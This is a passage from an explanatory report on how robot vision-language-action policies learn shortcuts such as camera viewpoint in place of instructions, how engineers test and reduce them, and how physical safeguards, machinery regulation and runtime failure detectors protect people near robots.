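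The synthetic images came from a model that redraws a scene from a different camera position. They were less effective than new demonstrations but required no additional time on the robot. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues cut objects out of the images and swapped them between scenes. They had recorded a banana only from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right without one. The shortcut degree was 0.8 before the swaps, and training on the edited images reduced it considerably. They have not shown that either kind of editing works on a collection as large as OXE, where it would require substantial resources and could introduce artefacts.

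### When more viewpoints make matters worse

More varied training data can strengthen a shortcut if the variations are correlated with the tasks. Xing and colleagues showed this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their ten tasks all required the arm to put a bowl on a plate, and differed in where the bowl started. When they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, the out-of-distribution success rate of a policy called MiniVLA fell to zero.

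The formula for normalised mutual information explains the result. With five tasks per viewpoint, C is about 4.6 bits and the normalised mutual information is 0.46. It rises to 1 with one task per viewpoint, because the view then identifies the task exactly. Engineers who moved the camera each time they started recording a new task would create the same problem.

Xing and colleagues got better results when they widened the range of views within each sub-dataset or brought the two ranges closer together. This helped all three policies they tested, including π0, which had extensive pretraining on robot data. As the variety increased, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they became able to do the right one, so a low shortcut rate does not by itself show that a robot can follow its instructions.

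### LIBERO-Plus

A broader test, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), alters seven features of the LIBERO tasks: the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. The original OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, succeeded in 15.6 per cent of the altered trials. Its success rate was 34.8 per cent with new backgrounds but 0.8 per cent with new camera positions. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6 per cent of trials overall.

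LIBERO-Plus measures how much performance falls when a scene changes. Unlike a test with swapped cues, it cannot show whether a robot failed because it followed a shortcut or because it could not handle an unfamiliar image.

### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, ran both kinds of test. Their method, DILL, tries to keep information about the view and lighting out of the numbers from which a policy chooses its actions:

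1. Take short video clips of robots and make copies with different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting or image noise.
2. Train a task encoder, a network that gives similar numbers to altered copies of the same clip. Train a domain encoder that gives similar numbers to different clips with the same alteration. A penalty discourages the two from carrying the same information.
3. Freeze both encoders and train the policy. The policy learns to predict the task encoder's numbers for the next few moments. It also produces a description of the current scene, with a penalty for overlap with the domain encoder's numbers.
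4. Choose actions from the prediction and the description. The finished robot runs without either encoder.

In the test with swapped cues, the camera showed five LIBERO tasks only from the left during training and five only from the right. Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which mattered.

| Training method | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut degree |
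|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Imitation plus altered videos | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Altered videos plus prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

Despite the method's name, the essential step in removing the shortcut was separating the task from the appearance of the scene, not prediction. The version without prediction had the lowest shortcut degree, and adding prediction mainly restored success on familiar pairings.

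Synthetic views greatly reduced the shortcut degree in the experiment by Xing and colleagues, while altered videos alone hardly helped in the one by Kim and colleagues. The results probably differed because the teams altered different data. Xing and colleagues altered the demonstrations that contained the misleading link, which supplied the missing pairs of task and view. Kim and colleagues altered other recordings used for pretraining, then fine-tuned the policy on LIBERO demonstrations in which the view still indicated the task.

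They also tested a real arm that had learned to act on red objects only from the left and blue objects only from the right. When the pairings were swapped, the arm succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time with ordinary imitation and 80.2 per cent with DILL, and the shortcut degree fell from 47.2 per cent to zero. On other tasks, DILL raised success from 64 to 82 per cent in scenes with moving backgrounds, cast shadows and clutter, none of which were among the alterations used to train the encoders.

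On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1 per cent across the four purely visual changes, which Kim and colleagues compare with 57.7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. The comparison looks different with the other results from *LIBERO-Plus* beside it:

| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of these four | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILL | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 50.8% |
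| OpenVLA-OFT, restricted version | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, standard version | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 69.6% |

Kim and colleagues left out policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, so that all the policies they compared worked from the same kind of image. That is a fair way to compare training methods, and DILL's advantage with new camera positions is very large. But DILL did worse than even the restricted OpenVLA-OFT under new lighting and backgrounds, and the standard OpenVLA-OFT beat DILL on the four-way average.

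DILL also succeeded in only 2.9 per cent of trials with reworded instructions, compared with 70.5 per cent for the restricted OpenVLA-OFT. Kim and colleagues do not report how their model scored on these trials without DILL, so the method may not have caused this weakness. Even so, a robot that no longer takes its task from the camera view may still fail to understand its instructions.

### The pretrained model also matters

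Xing and colleagues trace shortcuts to the training data, but Gerigk and colleagues found that different VLA models can learn very different rules from the same data. They fine-tuned each model on two LIBERO tasks, filmed from widely separated viewpoints, and then swapped the views. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the other task's bowl position. The shortcut rate was 99 per cent for π0 and 100 per cent for its successor π0.5, but zero for SmolVLA, a much smaller model.

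To isolate the effect of the pretrained vision-language model, the researchers replaced that part of SmolVLA and kept the rest of the design. The version with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, was the most prone to shortcuts. The version with Qwen2.5-VL also had a high shortcut rate, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general tests of vision and language. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models would follow the instruction. SmolVLA's shortcut rate of zero is not evidence of competence, since it completed only 10 per cent of the swapped trials.

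Gerigk and colleagues devised a measure called the action margin, which indicates a model's tendency to take the shortcut without running the robot. The action component represents its situation as a long list of numbers, *h*. They average these lists for each of the two pairings in training, which gives two reference points. For a swapped trial, *c*_task is the reference point with the same instruction and *c*_cue is the one with the same view:

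action margin = (distance from h to c_task − distance from h to c_cue) / distance from c_task to c_cue

If *h* lies 3 units from the task's reference point and 1 unit from the cue's, and the two points are 4 units apart, the margin is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A positive margin means that the model's internal state is closer to the reference point for the camera view. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, a higher margin generally went with a higher shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83).

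They then blocked the action component's access to one kind of input at a time, layer by layer, and recorded how the margin changed. In the three models they examined, image information pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back towards the task in later layers. In the models more prone to shortcuts, the instruction had only a weak corrective effect or even pushed the action towards the cue.

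### Task scrubbing

The remedy that Gerigk and colleagues propose, task scrubbing, makes the image a less dependable source of information about the task during training:

1. Label each demonstration with its task.
2. Attach a small classifier to the image tokens and train it to identify the task from them.
3. Reverse the classifier's training signal when it reaches the image network, so that the image network changes in ways that make the classifier fail.
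4. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations at the same time, and remove the classifier afterwards.

A new classifier could still identify the task from the image tokens after training, so the method doesn't erase the information. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the instruction becomes easier to learn from because it stays the same, while the image tokens keep changing as the classifier and the image network compete. In the terms used for Waterbirds, scrubbing lowers the cue's availability.

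The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% → 44% | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |

Scrubbing worked in two of π0.5's three runs, but in the other the shortcut rate stayed at about 90 per cent. The averages hide this difference. An engineer who trained π0.5 only once could easily get the bad result.

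The method also worked in another simulator, where the background colour revealed the task, and on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the left-hand cup was always purple and the right-hand cup always green. When the colours were swapped, a variant of SmolVLA took the shortcut in 17.5 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 100 per cent when the purple cup also came with a blue towel in the background. Scrubbing removed the shortcut in both cases, and success with the swapped cup and towel rose from zero to 100 per cent. Each of these results comes from a single training run and 40 swapped trials.

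The strength of the scrubbing must be tuned for each model and setting, and Gerigk and colleagues tuned it partly by success on swapped trials. Their results may therefore be somewhat optimistic, and a builder who does not suspect the cue would have no such trials to tune with. The team has tested the method only with two tasks at a time.

### Instructions can become cues too

A robot that is more strongly influenced by the instruction may still fail to connect the words with the right object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged red and blue objects, one above the other. In one kind of failure, the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was. In another, the policy took the top object regardless of the colour in the instruction.

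*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a robot responds to an instruction by repeating a movement or going to a location familiar from training. An instruction can affect the robot's action by helping the model find the named object in the image or by directly triggering a remembered movement. Methods that strengthen the instruction's overall influence strengthen both effects, so they may not help the robot reach the right object. The paper's method strengthens the first effect and suppresses the second.

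A test with two tasks provides limited evidence. A policy that linked each of the two instructions to a memorised movement might pass when engineers swapped the camera views, but it would fail if they moved the object.

### Training with masks

Engineers can also train a policy to focus on the relevant parts of an image. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* introduces a method, AFP, that trains a small network to predict a mask for each image. The mask gives high values to the robot and the objects that matter for the instruction, and low values to everything else. During fine-tuning, an added penalty grows with the difference between the mask and the policy's attention to the image. After training, the policy uses ordinary images without masks.

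The paper tested four models on eight simulated tasks. In unfamiliar scenes, which contained three to five irrelevant objects of random materials, π0.5's average success rose from 41 to 71 per cent. In familiar scenes, its success rose from 83 to 88 per cent. On a real arm, average success with added distractions rose from 27 to 53 per cent across five tasks, such as folding cloth and assembling a lamp, with 30 trials per task and condition.

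The overlap between the policy's attention and hand-drawn masks increased from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar simulated scenes. But the penalty trains the policy to produce this overlap, so the increase is not independent evidence that the policy had used a shortcut or stopped using one. Attention can also be a misleading measure of influence. In a separate experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to images. The instruction then appeared to dominate in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of swapped trials.

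AFP's better success rates are the stronger evidence, and they show that the policies became less sensitive to clutter. The paper does not report a shortcut rate or test a cue tied to a particular task. A mask probably could not remove a viewpoint cue, because the robot and the relevant objects look different from each side. It also would not remove a misleading colour on the object the robot is supposed to handle.

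### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What engineers must know or supply | Main cost | Reported change in shortcut rate or degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging demonstrations (Xing and colleagues) | Which factor is tied to the task | More recording on the robot | 0.6 to 0 |
| Synthetic views (Xing and colleagues) | The misleading factor, and a way to redraw it | Generating new images; possible artefacts | 0.6 to 0.15 |
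| DILL (Kim and colleagues) | Kinds of visual change that should not affect the task | 273 GPU-hours once, then 42% more computation in fine-tuning | 0.73 to 0.05 |
| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | The task shown in each demonstration, and swapped trials for tuning | Little extra computation, but tuning for each model | 99% to 0 for π0; 100% to 28% for π0.5 |
| AFP masks | Which parts of the image matter | Labelling masks by hand | Not measured |

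The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each team used different tasks, models and degrees of difficulty. Bridging demonstrations have the best support for a cue that engineers have already identified, because they worked on a real arm and it is clear why. They also need no change to the model. They take a lot of work to collect when camera, background, lighting and object positions are all correlated with the task.

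DILL and task scrubbing do not require anyone to identify the exact cue, so they are more attractive when nobody knows what the policy might be using. People still have to say which changes are irrelevant or which task each demonstration shows, and they can get this wrong. A background pattern may be irrelevant in one task and part of the goal in another, and Kim and colleagues warn that a policy trained to disregard it could then lose information it needs.

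### How the newest models cope with unfamiliar scenes

Recent models do much better on LIBERO-Plus than those in the original study. *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a policy built on a model that predicts how a scene will change, reports 87.8 per cent success across all seven kinds of change and 98.2 per cent on the original tasks. The next best policy in its comparison, π0.5, scored 85.7 per cent across the changes. ΔWAM handled new backgrounds and reworded instructions well, but was weaker with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

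*RoboSeed* (2026) found a larger drop for another recent model, ABot-M0. The model succeeded in 96.75 per cent of trials on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and 80.03 per cent on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without further training. The test ran each variant once, which is enough for a reliable overall average but not for judging any single variant.

Some builders have also changed how they collect data. According to Xing and colleagues, the teams behind π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid OXE and instead collect data with some factors fixed, such as the type of robot, and others varied systematically.

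π0.5 scored high on LIBERO-Plus, yet it took the shortcut in every swapped trial when Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks with different views. The results are compatible because the fine-tuning data differed. Broad pretraining may help a robot cope with a new background, but it does not stop the robot from learning a new shortcut from a few demonstrations. A laboratory could therefore introduce the fault itself by fine-tuning a strong model on its own tasks, each filmed from a different side.

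## Mistakes by machines in use, and safeguards that do not depend on recognition

To test whether a robot chose its task from the camera view, Gerigk and colleagues swapped the views and reran the trials. Mistakes outside the laboratory rarely get such a test. Someone films a machine doing something odd, and people explain it by the first resemblance they notice. They may be right, but a machine can make this kind of mistake without having learned anything, because engineers can write a misleading rule by hand.

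### The linesman's head

The real event most like the street lamp episode happened in October 2020, when the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United at home without a camera operator. The club had just switched to Pixellot, an automatic camera system, and had advertised its built-in "AI, ball-tracking technology", according to NDTV's *AI camera ruins football game by mistaking referee's bald head for ball* (2020). The camera kept leaving the play to follow a bald linesman. The Next Web's *AI mistakes referee's bald head for football* (2020) reported an Ayr supporter's complaint that he had missed his team's only goal.

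The footage doesn't show why the camera followed the linesman's head. The usual explanation appears in the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, which reported that the camera was designed to follow the light-coloured ball and that the autumn sun was gleaming on the linesman's head. This is a sensible guess, but the head was also round, and the linesman moved somewhat like the ball because he ran along the touchline to keep up with play. To find out which property mattered, someone would have had to give him a cap, wait for cloud or use an orange ball, and see whether the camera still followed him.

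The tracking system at the match confused a head with a ball, but this does not show that it had learned a shortcut. Even if gleam was the cue, a hand-written rule to follow the palest moving blob would produce the same footage, just as the colour limits in Yang's program would accept a red nose.

### The moon as a yellow traffic light

On 23 July 2021, a Tesla driver posted a video of his car's display, which repeatedly showed the low moon ahead as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) attributed the error to Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise.

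The video is good evidence of what the display showed, but the evidence that the car slowed down is weaker. The driver wrote that the car kept trying to slow down, but the speed on the screen did not seem to change. When asked about this, he said the slowing was not firm but he could feel it, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* (2021). The label and the slowing need separate evidence because a car's control program may give little weight to an object that appears on the display.

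SlashGear noted that the moon looked much yellower than usual that night. It was also round, bright and above the road, like a yellow traffic light, so the mistake resembles the one with the nose more than the one with the gleam. The car needs other evidence to tell the two apart, and a system that compared images over several seconds could get some from movement. As a car approaches a traffic light, the light grows and shifts in the image, while the moon stays the same size and in the same direction.

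According to Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, other owners reported similar mistakes with billboards and Burger King signs. If those reports are accurate, the car's criteria for a traffic light were too broad in more than one way. But an error rate cannot be calculated from such anecdotes, because they leave out the many signs and moons that cars passed without trouble. A trained network probably produced the label, but the video does not show which cue it used or whether that cue had been reliable in its training data.

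### The robot at the pepper plant

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot was one of two that lifted boxes of produce onto pallets, and the man worked for a company that installs such robots. The next day, The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) repeated a Yonhap news agency report that the machine had "apparently failed to differentiate him from the boxes". On this account, the death would be a real case of the red nose error.

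Police contradicted that account a day later. *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim's report for the Associated Press, quotes the head of investigations at the local station, who described the robot as a simple machine for moving boxes, not an advanced one powered by AI. Another officer, speaking anonymously, said the robot had clearly not confused a human with a box. Security video indicated that the man had approached holding a box, and the officer thought this had probably triggered the robot. Its arms seized the man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried the same police statements, so it does not confirm them independently.

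Video shows the man approaching with the box, but what triggered the robot is an officer's inference. The investigation was unfinished, and police were still considering a technical defect, a safety problem and human error. If the officer was right, the robot recognised the box correctly, and a better box detector would have set off the same movement. The plant lacked a safeguard that kept the arms still while a person was within reach.

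Court and safety records describe other injuries in which recognition played no part. The Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2026) in Queensland, Australia, summarises a case in which a robotic arm at a food packaging manufacturer restarted on 8 January 2025, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2026. The summary cites a lack of isolation (cutting off a machine's energy so that it cannot restart while someone is near it).

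An older American case also involved a machine that still had power. According to NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform*, a 23-year-old at a meat packing plant in Nebraska stepped onto a conveyor to watch a repair. The conveyor was off, but the light sensors and a robotic platform above it were still on. His foot tripped a sensor, and the platform came down and killed him. This kind of light sensor detects that something is present without classifying it, so misclassification did not cause the death.

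None of these cases shows a learned shortcut injuring anyone. They are too few to show that it never happens, especially because an investigator who didn't suspect a spurious cue would have no reason to test for one. But they show that a person can be in danger even when recognition works, so better recognition cannot be the only protection.

### Distance, speed and force

A safeguard can protect a person without identifying what the robot is reaching for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets out several such safeguards in the new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpieces and the task program. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether an arm is safe to work beside depends on how it is used. In its example, the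 same kind of task can be more dangerous with a small, hot metal bolt than with a large box of paper tissues.

Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* describes safeguards other than fences. A light curtain is a row of beams that can stop the robot when something breaks one of them. A safety scanner measures the distance to whatever is around the robot. The manufacturer can also build protective functions into the robot. When one of these safeguards halts the robot, it is called a protective stop. This needs no action by the person in danger, whereas an emergency stop usually requires someone to press a button.

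Speed and separation monitoring, one of the methods in Part 2, keeps a moving robot far enough from a person that it can stop before they meet. The distance has to allow for how far both move in the meantime. In simplified form:

distance = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + margin

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s is the robot's braking time, and d_s is the distance it covers while braking. The margin allows for measurement errors. The table uses invented values: a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 10 cm, and steady braking that takes 0.3 seconds from full speed.

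| Robot speed | Time to react and stop | Person moves | Robot moves | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 0.40 s | 64 cm | 25 cm | 99 cm |
| 0.25 metres per second | 0.175 s | 28 cm | 3 cm | 41 cm |

The calculation does not use the robot's label for the object. A strawberry picker with this safeguard would stop short of a man's face even if its detector classified his nose as a berry with complete confidence. Slowing the robot shortens the distance it needs, so people can work closer to it, but it can pick fewer berries.

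Stopping a machine whenever an object comes too close works better on a factory floor than in a strawberry field. On an empty floor, engineers can treat any such object as a possible person. A harvester has to put its gripper among leaves, stems and posts, and a sensor that reacted to all of these would stop it constantly. Engineers might then add a camera network trained to recognise people, but that network could also learn a shortcut, such as detecting orange vests instead of people. Sensors aimed at the aisle, where no plants grow, avoid some of this difficulty without learned recognition.

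Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but restricts how hard. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that the 2025 edition distinguishes passing contact, in which the person can move away, from clamping, in which they cannot. The edition limits pressure as well as force because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge. In an invented example, an arm pressing with 20 newtons exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 4 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a blade edge 2 cm long and 0.1 mm wide.

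A gentle arm would not by itself make Parsa and colleagues' harvester safe, because the harvester cuts stems with a blade. HarvestFlex's soft gripper has no blade, but it closes around the berry and pulls, so it would clamp a nose caught inside it. Its builders could limit the pull to slightly more than a strawberry stem can withstand. The robot then could not pull off a man's nose, however confident its detector was that the nose was a strawberry, although it might still hurt him.

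The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists, among the changes to Part 1 of the standard, a division of robots into two classes and a method for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot. Engineers can measure this force before the robot encounters an unfamiliar object, and the result does not depend on which objects they thought to show it.

However, ISO wrote the standard for industrial workplaces that are closed to the public or have restricted access, where the people nearby are working adults. Alexander's man walks onto the field. Autonomous farm machines have their own standards, and their designers have to plan for visitors and children as well as trained operators.

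### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will legally require this kind of protection on a wide range of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the current Machinery Directive. Manufacturers may keep selling machines that they placed on the market under the old rules before then. The regulation excludes cars, so it would not cover the Tesla in the moon video. It also excludes farm tractors, but not machinery mounted on them.

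Manufacturers must first remove hazards through the design or reduce them as far as possible, then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any that are left. Making the robot's pull too weak to injure anyone is a design measure, a scanner that stops the arm is a protective measure, and a sign telling people to keep away is a warning. Manufacturers also have to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee. They can easily foresee that someone will lean over the plants to watch the robot, even if they do not foresee that the person will have a red nose.

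The regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A harvester's manufacturer could therefore accept that the detector will sometimes misidentify objects, provided that the rest of the machine keeps those errors from hurting anyone.

Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can act with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. The movement limit is much easier to enforce than the task limit. Sensors in the joints can show that an arm is about to leave its permitted space, whereas a program that checks whether the arm is still picking strawberries has to recognise strawberries. But the movement limit might not prevent the nose episode, because the robot could stay within its permitted space throughout.

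Machine learning also affects how a manufacturer has to demonstrate safety. The regulation lists products that present a serious risk and raise a further concern, such as a lack of suitable standards, and sets a separate assessment procedure for them. The list includes learned components that ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. A network that stops the arm when it recognises a person could fall into this category. The network that finds strawberries would not if an independent scanner protected people, because finding fruit is not a safety function.

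The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is not clear whether the term includes a network that stopped learning before the machine went on sale. References to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and to a learning phase suggest a system that continues to change. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues for a broader meaning because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training and remains after learning stops. Intertek would gain business if more components needed assessment, but its technical point is sound. A network with fixed weights can contain a shortcut, and the networks in the Waterbirds experiments were not learning when researchers tested them.

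In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment under which the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead instructs the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the deadline for this is 2 August 2028, and manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

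Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* (2026) objects to the change because AI is increasingly taking over safety functions from mechanical guards or human judgement. EUROGIP replies in effect that the requirements are being moved rather than dropped. Much depends on what the Commission writes. If it takes all the time it has, the Machinery Regulation will have applied for more than 18 months before its new AI requirements are adopted. The general duties, including the one about errors in control logic, will apply during that time.

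### Detecting unfamiliar scenes and failing robots

Engineers can also try to detect when a policy is going wrong and stop it before it does harm. A failure detector calculates a score as the robot works, with higher scores meaning more cause for concern. The score might measure how much the current image differs from the training images, or how much several actions proposed by the policy differ from one another. Other detectors learn to recognise trouble from the numbers inside the policy, and *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this approach. *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict the risk of a planned action before a failure becomes visible.

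The detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A common way to choose one is conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. Record successful runs of the robot that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 10 per cent, and set the threshold so that about 90 per cent of the recorded maximums lie below it.
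4. During use, raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 recorded runs, the threshold would be the 90th maximum in ascending order. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the enlarged ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) writes the guarantee for a successful run as:

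P(score > threshold at any time during the run) ≤ δ

Here δ is the chosen rate, 0.1 in the example. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same approach and sets a separate threshold for each task at the 0.9 quantile of the maximums. Engineers can set such a threshold without staging accidents, as the title of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) suggests.

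The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. Suppose the highest scores in successful picks follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those in failed picks follow a similar curve with a mean of 2. Suppose also that a harvester makes 1,000 good picks and 50 bad ones, which takes about three hours at HarvestFlex's speed, and that a worker needs two minutes to deal with each false stop.

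| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False stops | Time lost to false stops | Failures missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 20% | 200 | 6 h 40 min | 6 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 100 | 3 h 20 min | 12 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 50 | 1 h 40 min | 18 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10 | 20 min | 31 |

In this example, false alarms at a rate of 10 per cent take more time than the picking, though that rate looks modest in an experiment. A grower who could tolerate only ten false stops would miss most of the failures. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but a score that separates the two curves more widely could reduce both.

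A threshold can also vary during a run. Suppose the score normally stays below 0.2 while the arm approaches a berry but reaches 0.8 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold would have to be near 0.8, so it would miss a suspicious 0.5 during the approach. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calls a constant threshold based on the maximum score simple but conservative. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead uses successful runs of familiar tasks to calculate a band of normal scores for each moment, and raises an alarm when the score rises above that band. Its tests cover three VLA policies, including π0, and tasks that the detector has not seen. In these tests, π0 predicts 50 actions at a time but carries out only five before planning again, so there are frequent chances to interrupt it.

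An alarm raised after the blade has closed is of little use to the person in front of it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* measures detection time as a fraction of the longest run for the task. If the longest run has 101 steps, numbered from 0, an alarm at step 25 has a detection time of 0.25. The paper warns that a low detection time can be misleading, because a detector can get one by raising the alarm immediately in every run. Such a detector would catch every failure, but it would also stop every pick that would have succeeded.

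The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that conditions have not changed. If engineers set the threshold on sunny days, ordinary picks in the evening might produce high scores and constant alarms. *SAFECAST* examines whether deliberately altered examples can make a detector more reliable when conditions shift. For strawberries, these could include familiar plants under different light, so that the detector learns which changes cause failures.

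### A confident mistake

A robot that follows a shortcut may be just as certain as one that follows the right rule. Alexander's robot follows a rule that fits the nose as well as it fits a berry, so the arm moves smoothly and efficiently towards the nose. All its proposed actions would lead there, so a score based on disagreement between them would stay low. A detector for jerky motion, repeated attempts or a slipping grip would register nothing unusual until the man reacted.

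A score that measures unfamiliarity has a better chance of catching a mistake, depending on the information it uses. In the next table, a hypothetical detector rates objects for redness, roundness and visible seeds on scales from 0 to 1. A typical training berry has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 1. The detector raises an alarm when an object's straight-line distance from those values is more than 0.25.

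| Object | Redness | Roundness | Seeds | Distance using red and round | Distance using all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ripe berry | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Red nose | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

A detector that uses only the policy's two cues would rate the nose as more normal than a long berry, so no threshold could flag the nose without also flagging the berry. The nose stands out clearly once the detector also uses the seeds. A detector that takes its information from inside the policy may therefore miss the same things as the policy. That information might still include the seeds, even if the policy ignores them when it acts. Similarly, some networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise birds better than their answers suggested.

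The rest of the scene may help too. If the training images never contained a face, a detector that uses the whole image should raise an alarm as the man approaches. But a camera on the gripper may show little except the nose by the time the arm is close. And if people often stood near the plants during the runs used to set the threshold, a face would no longer be unusual. The lamp is easier to catch before the engineers retrain the robot, because the whole evening scene is unfamiliar. After they retrain it in many kinds of light, the evening scene no longer raises an alarm.

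Some mistakes involve no unfamiliar object. In the swapped trials of Gerigk and colleagues, the robot received a known instruction and a known camera view, and only the combination was new. A detector that checked the image and the instruction separately would classify both as normal, even though π0 did the wrong task almost every time. To catch this, the detector would have to check whether the action matched the instruction, a connection the policy had failed to learn.

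The objection is therefore strong against detectors that rely on a policy's own uncertainty, and weaker against those that use other information. Engineers could train a detector on examples of wrong objects, including noses, but they would have to think of those objects first, and they could then also add them to the picker's training data.

A second detector helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose that each of two camera networks misses 24 per cent of dangerous approaches. If their misses are independent, both fail in about 6 per cent of cases. If both miss the same approaches because they take anything red and round for a strawberry, the figure stays at 24 per cent. A scanner that measures distance can also fail, perhaps because of dust or a wet leaf on its cover, but a man's red nose would not cause it to let the arm come closer.
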